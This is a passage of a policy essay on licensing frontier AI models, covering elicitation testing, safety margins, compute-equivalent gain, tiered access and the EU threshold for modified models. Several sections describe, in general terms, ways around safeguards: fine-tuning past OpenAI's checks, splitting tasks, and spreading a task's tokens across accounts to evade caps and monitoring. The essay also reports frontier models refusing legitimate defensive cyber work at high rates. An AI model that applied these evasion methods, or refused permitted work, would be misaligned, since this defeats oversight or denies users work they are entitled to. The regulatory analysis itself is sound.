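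Today much of this access depends on the developer's goodwill, but a licensing authority could refuse to consider an application without it. The authority would also have to make sure that the model it approved was the one its testers had examined, because developers often keep changing a model in the weeks before release. The approval could identify the exact weights, and any later change by the developer would then need at least a comparison test.

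### Objections to a demanding standard

Developers could object that the "state of the art" changes from month to month, so they cannot know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. The regulator could respond by publishing a dated test specification and judging each application by the version in force when it arrived. This would make the duty predictable, but people who misuse models will use new methods before the next version covers them. The regulator would therefore need to revise the specification often and let testers add a newly published method when it is clearly relevant to the decision.

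The cost of testing may also favour large firms. Repeating the $3,550 set of hacking tests described earlier for three misusers, with four set-ups each, would cost about $43,000 in computing. Staff would cost more, since five specialists working for 20 business days amounts to 100 days of skilled labour, not counting the time to build new tests. The Code lets smaller companies submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluators, but it holds them to the same elicitation standard. That seems right, since a misuser gains as much from a small firm's dangerous model as from a large firm's. A regulator could help small firms meet the standard by sharing its tests and scaffolds or paying for part of the work.

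The Code also waives outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The waiver saves money, but two models with equal scores in a simple set-up may respond differently to elicitation. In Starace's tests, changing the scaffold affected Claude Opus 4.7 far more than GPT-5.5. A regulator could ask for a short elicitation test of both models before granting the waiver.

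The strongest objection to worst-case testing is that it can overstate the real risk. If a model stays on its developer's servers, outsiders cannot use the helpful-only version unless they steal it or get past the safeguards. Harmless substitute tasks and feedback on answers can also inflate the elicited score. A regulator should therefore consider both the elicited score and the protected score, and give the protected score more weight when the developer controls access and has shown that its safeguards resist attack. For open-weight models, the regulator should base its decision on the elicited score.

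The regulator also needs a comparison to judge how much of the danger comes from the model itself. Wei and colleagues gave their attacker no outside information so that they could isolate the model's contribution. A biology test could do this by giving a second group the same money, time and search tools, but only the models already on the market. If that group did equally well, refusing to license the new model would prevent little harm, though the absolute limit discussed earlier would still apply.

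## Setting the safety margin and the length of the approval

After testing, the regulator has a score for the model and a limit that the model must not reach. It still has to decide how far below the limit the score must be and how long the approval should last. Reactor regulation also uses safety margins, but the best-known one covers only measurement error.

### The reactor's 2 per cent

Engineers have to calculate whether a reactor's emergency cooling could cope with a burst pipe. If they use the method in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, they must assume that the reactor had been running at 1.02 times its licensed power or more. The extra 2 per cent allows for instrument error. Operators work out a reactor's power from the flow and temperature of its water, so a meter that reads slightly low would let the core run slightly above its licensed power.

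In *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000), the NRC let operators use an allowance smaller than 2 per cent if they could show that their instruments justified it. Its staff had searched the records of the original rule, from the early 1970s, and found no stated basis for the 2 per cent figure. They concluded that the allowance covered only errors in measuring power. The NRC later allowed the two units at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, to use most of this allowance to increase output, raising each unit's licensed power from 3,951 to 4,016 megawatts.

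Better meters could shrink the reactor's margin because the power itself stays at the level the operator sets. An AI model's margin has to cover both the elicitation gap, which is also a measurement error, and any growth in capability while the approval lasts. Better testing reduces only the part of the margin that covers the elicitation gap.

The Code of Federal Regulations also lets an applicant estimate the uncertainty in its whole analysis instead of using the fixed 2 per cent. The applicant must then show a high probability that the plant would stay within the safety criteria. An AI regulator could ask for the same, but it would need an estimate of how fast an approved model improves.

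### Compute-equivalent gain

Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may represent more or less progress than ten points on a quiz. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them all into training compute. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is

CEG = C′ / C

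where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would bring a model without the enhancement up to the enhanced model's score. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times more training would have.

One of their conversions concerns a method for choosing among a model's answers to mathematics problems. Researchers had trained a second model to check every step of a solution, where an earlier method had checked only the final answer. The change raised the score by about 8 points. With the earlier method, a model trained with roughly 200 times as much compute scored 72 per cent and the smaller model 52 per cent, a difference of 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the 8 points are worth

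CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8

Two data points fix that line, so the answer is rough.

Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Most of the enhancements they studied had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1 per cent of the training cost, but running an enhanced model sometimes cost 100 times more than running the original. Epoch AI's summary of the paper puts the typical gain between 5 and 30.

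These figures describe models up to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warned that researchers tend to publish the tests that make their methods look best. The measure is also unreliable where extra training barely helps, because even a small improvement then seems equivalent to a vast amount of compute. For one mathematics test, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some estimates that high implausible. The measure is also of little use for agents, since no amount of training lets a model run code without a tool for running it.

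A later paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), studies improvements to training and treats the gain from them as a function of compute, because the same improvement can be worth more in a larger model. A regulator therefore should not apply a gain measured on a small model to a frontier model.

Davidson and colleagues also suspected that enhancements used together would add less than the sum of their separate gains, and a result in *Thomson* (2026) fits this. Further training alone raised the average score of Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model, by 6.8 points, from 65.1 to 71.9 per cent. A method that uses four times as much computing on each question added 6.1 points to the original model. Together, the two enhancements added 8.8 points, less than the 12.9 points their separate gains add up to.

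Some of the techniques from 2023 may add little now, because developers train models to plan, retry and check their work. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests this is why a strong model in a plain coding agent tends to close the gap that a specialised harness opened for a weaker model. Yet *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol still did better with procedures that developers had written for it, although it had the information and tools to work them out itself. These results are in percentage points, so they do not settle whether gains of 5 to 20 times are still typical.

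### How long a fixed model stays below the limit

Suppose the regulator sets the limit as a time horizon, L, and the testers measure a horizon of S. Let D be the time in which outsiders' improvements double the horizon of one fixed model. After a time t, the horizon is

h(t) = S × 2^(t/D)

Setting h(t) equal to L and solving for t gives the time at which the model reaches the limit:

T = D × log₂(L/S)

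Suppose a model's measured horizon is S = 4 hours, the limit is L = 16 hours, and the horizon doubles every D = 8 months. The horizon has to double twice, so the model reaches the limit after 16 months. If the test understated the horizon by half, the model started at 8 hours and reaches the limit after 8 months.

The table varies the hypothetical doubling time and the error in the test, with the same S and L.

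| Doubling time, D | Test accurate | True horizon twice the score | True horizon four times the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | At the limit already |
| 8 months | 16 months | 8 months | At the limit already |
| 16 months | 32 months | 16 months | At the limit already |

A fourfold error is possible if the testers are careless, since a larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate of the cyber horizon sevenfold.

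A regulator could handle testing error in the way the second reactor method does. If the error, counted in doublings, follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that the model will stay below the limit for

T = D × [log₂(L/S) − 1.645σ]

With σ = 0.5, the true horizon is usually between about 70 and 140 per cent of the measured one, and the approval shortens from 16 months to about nine. This calculation assumes D is known, and uncertainty about D would shorten the approval further.

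The same formula gives the margin for an approval of fixed length. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, so a model approved under a 16-hour limit could start at no more than 2 hours. If the test might have understated the horizon by half, the regulator could accept a score of no more than 1 hour.

Real growth may be less smooth than this. For example, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 at once by changing two settings. A short approval protects against gradual growth but not against a jump in its first month. So the margin on the first day has to cover the largest single jump the regulator thinks plausible, however short the approval is.

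### The missing doubling time

Published doubling times, such as The Decoder's headline figure of six months for offensive cyber capability, compare successive models, so they don't give D directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats the horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, and notes that the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. An approved model gets no more of its developer's training compute, and it can't benefit from new designs for training from scratch. Its horizon will therefore probably take longer to double than the published times, though it may grow quickly just after release, when outsiders first build tools for it.

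*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) comes closer to what a regulator needs. It plots the best scores models reach after post-training against the compute used for their original training, and compares the curves for successive periods. This removes the effect of larger training runs, but later models may still have had better training data.

An early attempt to forecast the growth itself was *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, published in March 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Lifland, Becker and Campos extended the work of Davidson and colleagues to estimate how the compute-equivalent gain from enhancements rises over time. They did so for SaferAI, which wanted to assess the risk of a model's weights being released or stolen. They called their estimates very rough and much of the work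 guesswork, and concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well enhancements combine, and direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of measurements of the compute-equivalent gain on an average task.

The best evidence would come from rerunning an old model with newer methods, but few people have published such tests. Davidson and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 beat the newer GPT-4 on a programming test when GPT-3.5 ran in a 2023 scaffold that searches through many possible solutions and GPT-4 had a simple prompt. The scaffold used about 80 times as much computing as a single answer would have. *DCAS* (2026) ran the same fine-tuned weights in two releases of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. They scored 55.8 per cent in the older release and 57.2 in the newer one, a difference small enough to be chance.

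The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores for the same models in different scaffolds. On software repairs, GPT-4o scored between 23.2 and 38.8 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 33.6 and 53.6 per cent. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined, the range was only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. The scores come from separate publications and do not follow one model over time, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time.

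Newer models may also speed up the improvement of older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models wrote scaffolds to help a fixed, weaker model answer questions about what people know and believe. The weaker model could write a useful scaffold for itself, but those written by stronger models helped it substantially more. If this holds for dangerous tasks, every new frontier model gives outsiders a better way to improve models already approved, and D could get shorter during an approval.

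A regulator could measure D directly by keeping copies of approved models and testing them every six months on the same secret tasks, with the best current methods and the same budget in dollars. If a model's horizon went from 4 to 5 hours in six months, D would be

6 / log₂(5/4) ≈ 19 months

The estimated growth rate would be very uncertain at first. If each measurement could be wrong by 25 per cent either way, the same results would fit anything from a doubling time of under six months to no growth at all. Several rounds of testing, or tests of many models, would narrow the range.

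### Margins in the EU Code and company policies

Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice already requires a safety margin. Developers must define measurable risk levels based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model has not reached. When they decide whether the risk is acceptable, they must apply a margin that accounts for three kinds of uncertainty. The Code's examples are capability improvements after the assessment, tests that don't bring out the model's full capability, and safeguards that people bypass or disable.

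The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate for the systemic risk" but doesn't specify its size. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but must do so in advance, which prevents them from relaxing the standard just before a release. Developers must also act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Their report to the AI Office must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. A regulator could ask them to state D and the error in S when they describe these conditions, since those assumptions are the most likely to fail.

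Company policies have rarely put a number on the margin. Davidson and colleagues describe one exception, Anthropic's 2023 policy. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and treated the danger threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. Anthropic presented these low pass marks as a buffer. How much later growth they would have covered depends on how quickly better methods raise success rates.

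Two years later, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 25 per cent for how it allowed for post-training enhancements. The company wrote in its policy that "we incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments", but did not give the size of the uncertainty or of any buffer. The paper suggested that the company forecast how quickly enhancements will progress and explain how it treats reasoning models, which often improve when users pay for more computing.

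METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a policy written to fit the Code might look like. METR does not present it as a recommendation, and it binds no company. Under the framework, the safety margin depends on the level of uncertainty. The developer runs light tests during development each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubles. It fully reassesses its most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

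One exception applies when a model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. If outsiders can improve the model, the developer cannot know whether its capabilities have changed unless somebody has tested it with the newest methods. The light tests have a similar weakness. An outsider's scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 improves a model more than two doublings of compute would, but a developer that counts only its own training would not notice it.

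In METR's draft, a model reaches one cyber danger level when it succeeds half the time at challenges that take an expert eight hours. With the hypothetical doubling time D of eight months, a model's horizon grows by a factor of 1.7 in six months. To stay below eight hours until the next full assessment, the model would have to start with a horizon of 4.8 hours or less. If the test might have understated the horizon by half, the measured horizon would have to be 2.4 hours or less.

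### What a wide margin costs

The main reason for a wide margin is that nobody has a reliable value of D for any model, and testing errors tend to make a model look less capable than it is. The Code invokes the precautionary principle when scientific data are not yet sufficient to assess a risk fully. A mistaken approval can also be harder to reverse than an overcautious refusal, because a regulator can approve a refused model later, but nobody can recall open weights that people have already downloaded.

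However, a wide margin blocks models that would have stayed safe. In the two-year example, the regulator would refuse a model with a 3-hour horizon, less than a fifth of the limit. A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's owner too, and refusing it would lose or delay that benefit. Under the Code, developers should also keep their measures proportionate to the risk, for example by reducing biological dangers without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities.

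Cautious assumptions can also accumulate, as they did for reactors. Besides the extra 2 per cent of power, Appendix K requires engineers to add 20 per cent to the heat from decaying fission products and to assume the most damaging single failure of the cooling equipment. By 2000 the NRC had evidence that assumptions like these had added hundreds of degrees Fahrenheit to the predicted peak temperature of the fuel's metal casing. A 1 per cent change in power alters that temperature by only about 15 degrees, so giving up part of the 2 per cent margin reduced safety very little.

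An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it assumed a wealthy misuser, removed every refusal, told the model after each attempt whether it was right, and then doubled the score and added two years of growth. It should list each allowance separately and check that no two cover the same uncertainty. But the NRC relaxed its rule after decades of experiments, and an AI regulator has almost no experiments to justify a similar step.

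For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the regulator can set a smaller safety margin if it grants shorter approvals. With D at eight months, a six-month approval needs room for 1.7-fold growth, compared with eightfold growth for a two-year approval. Davidson and colleagues add that the margin can be smaller if the developer watches how customers use the model and cuts off dangerous enhancements. But shorter approvals mean that the regulator must test more often and that businesses building on the model cannot be sure it will still be available next year.

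An expiry date does little for open weights, because people can keep using their copies after it passes. The margin would have to cover the model's whole useful life. If that were five years and the model's horizon doubled every eight months throughout, the horizon would grow about 180-fold. Under a 16-hour limit, the regulator could then approve only models with a horizon of about five minutes or less, and few models worth releasing would pass. The growth rate is unlikely to stay constant for five years, since enhancements appear to add less when people combine them, but the regulator would need to test old models repeatedly to know when growth slows. Until it has those results, it must either refuse many open-weight models that would never have reached the limit or accept a risk it cannot measure.

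## Limiting who may modify or extend the approved model

A regulator can accept a smaller safety margin if outsiders cannot use every known method of improving the model. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer decides who gets an account, which tools the model can use and whether customers may fine-tune it. A licence could require the developer to get permission before relaxing those restrictions. Such conditions work fairly well against fine-tuning and large token budgets, but poorly against scaffolds that customers run themselves.

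### Approving a configuration

If a regulator approved only the weights, the developer could remove a filter or open a fine-tuning service and keep its approval. The regulator could instead approve a configuration, which would list the weights, the safeguards, the tools the model may use, the customers, and the fine-tuning they may do. The developer would need the regulator's consent to change any of these, just as TVA needed the NRC's consent to raise the power at Browns Ferry. One model could have several approved configurations. For example, the public might use a filtered version that nobody can fine-tune, while vetted hospitals fine-tune the same weights on medical records.

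In the earlier notation, let K be the approved configuration and E_K(t) the set of enhancements that exist at time t and that K permits. The best score a user can reach within the conditions is

U(K, t, B) = max S(M, e), over all e in E_K(t) with cost(e) ≤ B

The regulator can approve a model whose C is above the limit, as long as U stays below it. But anyone who steals the weights or gets past the safeguards can reach C. U can also grow, because people keep inventing methods that the conditions allow, such as better prompts. The regulator therefore still needs a margin, though the margin has to cover fewer kinds of growth.

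### Conditions on the original developer

Williams and colleagues list duties that a law could place on original developers to reduce the risk from later modification. Their examples mostly concern fine-tuning. How far the same duties could apply to scaffolds and token budgets depends on what the developer can see and control.

| Condition | Fine-tuning | Scaffolds | Larger token budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
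| Test for risky modifications | Methods known at the time | Scaffolds known at the time | Up to the largest budget tested |
| Monitor modifications | Training data and tuned models | Only calls to the model | Tokens used by each account |
| Cap modifications | Computing or number of examples | Only tools the developer runs | Tokens per account |
| Vet customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| State safe operating limits | By contract, easy to check | By contract, hard to check | By contract, fairly easy to check |
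| Share information | Helps careful modifiers | Helps careful modifiers | Helps careful modifiers |

Testing shows what the other conditions should prohibit. The developer would have to look for modifications that raise the risk and guard against any it found. If fine-tuning on virology papers took a model past the limit and fine-tuning on contracts did not, the configuration could permit contracts and exclude virology papers. Nobody can predict every modification, so a list of permitted modifications is safer than a list of prohibited ones, although it delays harmless modifications that nobody thought to test.

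A developer that hosts fine-tuning can inspect the training data. Williams and colleagues suggest that it revoke a customer's access if it finds data specific to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, or finds that fine-tuning has weakened the safeguards. Inspecting the data is not enough alone, because one team got past OpenAI's checks when it fine-tuned GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. The developer could also test every tuned model with a fixed set of dangerous requests before the customer may use it.

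Williams and colleagues give the example of a cap that blocks fine-tuning using more than 10 per cent of the original training compute, or requires extra checks above that level. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the cap would be 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning typically needs far less, so the cap would affect only heavy retraining, and only if the developer added up successive jobs on the same tuned model.

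A cap on tokens could do more. In the earlier example of an eight-hour limit, capping each task at 10 million tokens would hold the interpolated horizon to about 4.9 hours. But the developer sees accounts and conversations, and has to guess which of them belong to the same task. If a customer saved the agent's notes and continued the task from two more accounts, losing nothing in the handover, the task would get 30 million tokens and the horizon would be about 10 hours.

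Vetting makes that trick harder, because the customer has to prove an identity for each account. The developer could turn away people based in a rogue state or people who had broken the rules with another model, though sharing the names of rule-breakers would require a central register. Vetting covers fine-tuning, scaffolds and token budgets, since nobody can use a hosted model without an account. However, it may not cover the customer's own customers, because a software firm can pass requests from thousands of strangers to the model through one vetted account.

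The developer can also state in its terms how much fine-tuning, which tools and how many tokens its tests covered, and prohibit anything beyond that. Williams and colleagues suggest that the developer specify the point at which a modifier has probably used up the safety margin. These limits mostly help well-meaning modifiers, who might otherwise weaken a safeguard without knowing it. Information about the model's capabilities and weaknesses helps them too, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers to share some of it. A detailed list of dangerous modifications would also help people who want to misuse the model, so the developer may have to share the details only with vetted customers.

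A developer barred from training on certain data could get around these duties by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data. Williams and colleagues suggest holding responsible whoever has economic authority over the work. Once the weights are public, people can run the model without the developer, so the limits on tools, fine-tuning, tokens and users no longer hold.

### What a developer sees of a customer's scaffold

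When a customer runs an agent on its own computer and uses a hosted model, the developer can read the text the scaffold sends with each call, count the tokens and identify the account, but it cannot see the scaffold's code or what the customer's computer does between calls. If the scaffold collects ten answers and keeps the one that passes a test, the developer sees ten similar requests and may never learn which answer the customer used. Land's system sent its puzzles to models from three companies, so each company could see only part of the work.

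A rule against a particular kind of scaffold would therefore be very hard to enforce, but the developer can screen the calls. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes how this works for cybersecurity. A probe reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate model then examines the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. The method works with any scaffold, as long as the calls reveal what the customer is doing.

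Someone misusing a model can hide a task's purpose by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces, so a developer has to compare conversations to catch it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations for GPT-6 Astra, and gave its monitoring more context on high-risk users.

Developers have much more control when they run the scaffold themselves. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which scans a customer's software for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer, although only vetted customers can call Mythos 5.1 directly. A regulator could approve a powerful model for use only inside a product like this, where the developer can fix the scaffold, tools and token budget.

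### Tiered access in September 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 as two configurations with identical weights. Fable 5.1 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxed some of these safeguards for vetted people and organisations, at first in the life sciences. Anthropic planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future".

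The cyber tests show roughly how far apart the two configurations are. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had to turn known crashes in an older version of Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's usual defences removed. With its safeguards off, it succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The filters fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. For the public, U was therefore close to Opus 4.8's score, while C was at least as high as Mythos 5.1's. This gap lasts only while the filters hold, and Anthropic judged them extremely difficult but not impossible to bypass.

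Anthropic also distinguished between kinds of work in a way that a regulator could copy into a license condition. Fable 5.1 may look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but its safeguards block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with.

OpenAI set similar limits on Astra, the first model it rated Critical (the level above High) in cybersecurity. It planned to reserve advanced cyber work for a small group of testers at first, then extend it to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

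OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Blue and a further tier, Red, as they stood in August, before Astra. Blue gave defenders the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol without its outer filters. Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained further for security work. On a set of requests for advanced hacking help, Sol completed 1.5 per cent with the filters and 2.0 per cent without them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. Sol's resistance to these requests evidently came almost entirely from its training, so a configuration that listed the filters but not the weights would have missed the larger change. OpenAI controlled access to both tiers through identity checks, monitoring, limits on use and legal attestations, and required hardware security keys for individual accounts from 1 September.

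No regulator imposed these limits, and both companies can loosen them. According to Fortune, OpenAI intended to give more defenders access to Astra's cyber abilities once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Under a configuration approval, OpenAI would have had to show the regulator its evidence first.

### The Wi-Fi router precedent

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has faced a similar problem with Wi-Fi routers. A router's approval covers particular frequencies and power levels, but owners may be able to replace the software, or firmware, that controls them. Volunteers write alternative firmware that adds features and can provide security fixes.

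In 2015 the FCC set software security requirements to protect the approved radio settings. According to EFF, a digital-rights group, these unintentionally locked open-source developers out of routers entirely. Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* (2016) notes that some makers, such as Asus, still promised to keep supporting people who modify their routers.

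Another FCC proposal that year drew thousands of comments from people who feared it would encourage manufacturers to prevent modifications. The agency's Julius Knapp acknowledged this response in a post that Ronan (2015) copied to a mailing list in *FCC update re*. The Software Freedom Law Center also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the FCC had no authority over software that does not affect the radio transmitter (*SFLC Files Comment with FCC Arguing Against Overbroad Rules*, 2015).

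In August 2016 the FCC announced a $200,000 settlement with the router maker TP-Link. The company had sold routers with a setting that let users exceed the approved power on certain restricted channels, which broke section 15.15(b) of the FCC's rules, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*. TP-Link's fix had blocked all third-party software, according to CommLawBlog (2016), a blog by communications lawyers. The FCC's enforcement chief, Travis LeBlanc, said makers must protect the radio settings but users "are otherwise free to customize their routers", as Legal Newsline reported.

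TP-Link also agreed to work with open-source developers and chip makers on letting owners install other firmware. This commitment seems to have been weaker than the requirement to allow such firmware that EFF described. According to Solutions Review, TP-Link agreed to investigate security measures that would permit it on some routers. No FCC rule requires a router to accept outside software, as CommLawBlog points out. TP-Link's violation concerned the 2.4-gigahertz band, while the rules that led to the lockouts governed the 5-gigahertz band, so the FCC was using this case to fix side effects of a different policy.

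Locking the whole router was probably the cheapest way to protect the radio settings. Makers risked a fine if they blocked too little, but faced no comparable penalty for blocking harmless changes. A licensed AI developer would have the same incentive and a harder engineering problem. A router maker can in principle protect the radio settings separately from the rest of the software, but an AI model uses much the same ability to find flaws for a defender as for an attacker. An AI regulator should therefore include the duty to allow harmless modifications in the approval from the start, and require the developer to report how many legitimate requests it blocks.

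### Innovation, privacy and market power

Williams and colleagues warn that developers may respond to these duties by banning modification outright. Refusals already hinder some useful work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks could stop legitimate tasks, including some not obviously related to cybersecurity.

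Tiered access makes part of that work possible again. The security firm SpecterOps, an early customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished in under a day work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish this testimonial, so it is weak evidence of the typical benefit, but it indicates what a defender may lose by being outside the programme. Placing conditions on the original developer also spares small firms the cost of direct regulation. Williams and colleagues expect that cost to fall hardest on start-ups, and would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

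Surveillance is harder to avoid. To enforce the conditions, a developer has to screen prompts and training data that may include medical records or trade secrets. Williams and colleagues are particularly concerned that the developer might store chat logs for long periods. Anthropic already screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic, so a licence would not introduce the practice. The licence could restrict screening by limiting how long the developer keeps the data and letting staff read only flagged conversations. But a developer that deletes everything quickly cannot detect a task that someone has spread over several weeks, so the regulator has to decide how much privacy to give up for better detection.

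The conditions also give developers power over firms that may compete with them. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, and it also decides which defenders may use Astra's full abilities. A security firm that wants to build on Mythos 5.1 needs the approval of Anthropic, which sells Claude Security. tbreak reported that Mythos 5.1 was at first limited to a set of US organisations, which would have put foreign security firms at a disadvantage. These accounts contain no evidence that either company has refused a rival for commercial reasons, but an outsider would have trouble finding out.

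A regulator could publish the criteria for access, set a deadline for decisions and hear appeals. It could also have a public body do the vetting, which would remove the conflict of interest. But that body might have many thousands of organisations to vet, and defenders would still face attacks while they waited for a decision.

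## Deciding which modifications need their own approval

Even under strict licence conditions, some customers will fine-tune the model or build agents on it, and the conditions do not bind people who have downloaded the weights. A regulator therefore has to decide when someone who modifies the model needs their own approval. It will spend most of its time on harmless changes if everyone has to apply, but it will miss the few changes that make a model dangerous if it sets the threshold too high. The European Union already has such a threshold, although anyone who crosses it takes on legal duties and does not have to wait for permission.

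### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. It does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is the training compute that the modifier used:

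modification compute > ⅓ × original training compute

A modifier who does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same data takes more computing when the model is larger. Its guidelines approximate training compute for many language models as

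C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. If a modifier retrains all the weights, P is the same in both jobs and cancels out. The modifier then crosses the threshold only by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. One model in the Commission's examples learned from 36 trillion tokens, so the threshold would be 12 trillion. A firm that fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times, would use 30 million.

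For an ordinary general-purpose model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. It must document the change, summarise the data it added and have a copyright policy for those data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The new provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. It can contest the systemic-risk classification by arguing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, but not by citing its safeguards. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that providers who break these duties face fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

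The threshold does not apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any further training by that company, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the Commission decides case by case who made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer who never holds the weights might therefore not count as the modifier.

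The one-third figure appears not to have changed in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* lists the main amendments in the Digital Omnibus, which became applicable in July, and none concerns modifiers. It also dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, but the year is probably a mistake, because the Commission's document is dated exactly a year earlier. The AI Office has since published questions and answers that cover models modified by others. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* says they explain how duties may shift with the level of modification and with operational control, but it does not mention a new threshold.

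### A model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose the approved model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The one-third threshold would then be about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A fine-tuning job that used 1 per cent of the original compute, which is more than most such jobs need, would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 3 per cent of the threshold.

If the developer kept its training compute secret and the modifier could not estimate it, the threshold would fall fiftyfold, to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the same job would exceed it. A developer's secrecy can therefore impose duties on its customers even when they modify the model in the same way. The Commission accepts estimates that the modifier believes are accurate to within 30 per cent, so a modifier has a strong incentive to find such an estimate.

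In one of its examples, the Commission assumes an H100 processor running at half its peak speed. At that rate, the 1 per cent job takes about 2.8 million processor-hours, and a job at the one-third threshold takes 94 million. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the two jobs would cost about $5.6 million and $187 million. OpenAI imagined a misuser of gpt-oss with a seven-figure budget, which would buy less than 2 per cent of this larger model's original compute.

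Adding a scaffold or raising the token budget uses no training compute, so neither change can trigger the indicator, however much it improves the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a company that builds a product on someone else's model with only modest fine-tuning. That company is the provider of an AI system and may have duties for the product, but it takes on none of the duties of a model provider.

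Several firms can also modify a model in turn while each stays below the threshold. If three firms each add training worth 30 per cent of the original compute, the model has received 90 per cent more training, yet no firm has exceeded the threshold.

The European Commission could treat a modification below the compute threshold as significant, because the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines are not legally binding. But in its published answers to common questions, it says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as using more than a third of the original compute. A firm that uses less therefore has little reason to expect the Commission to treat it as a provider.

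### Modified models in American law

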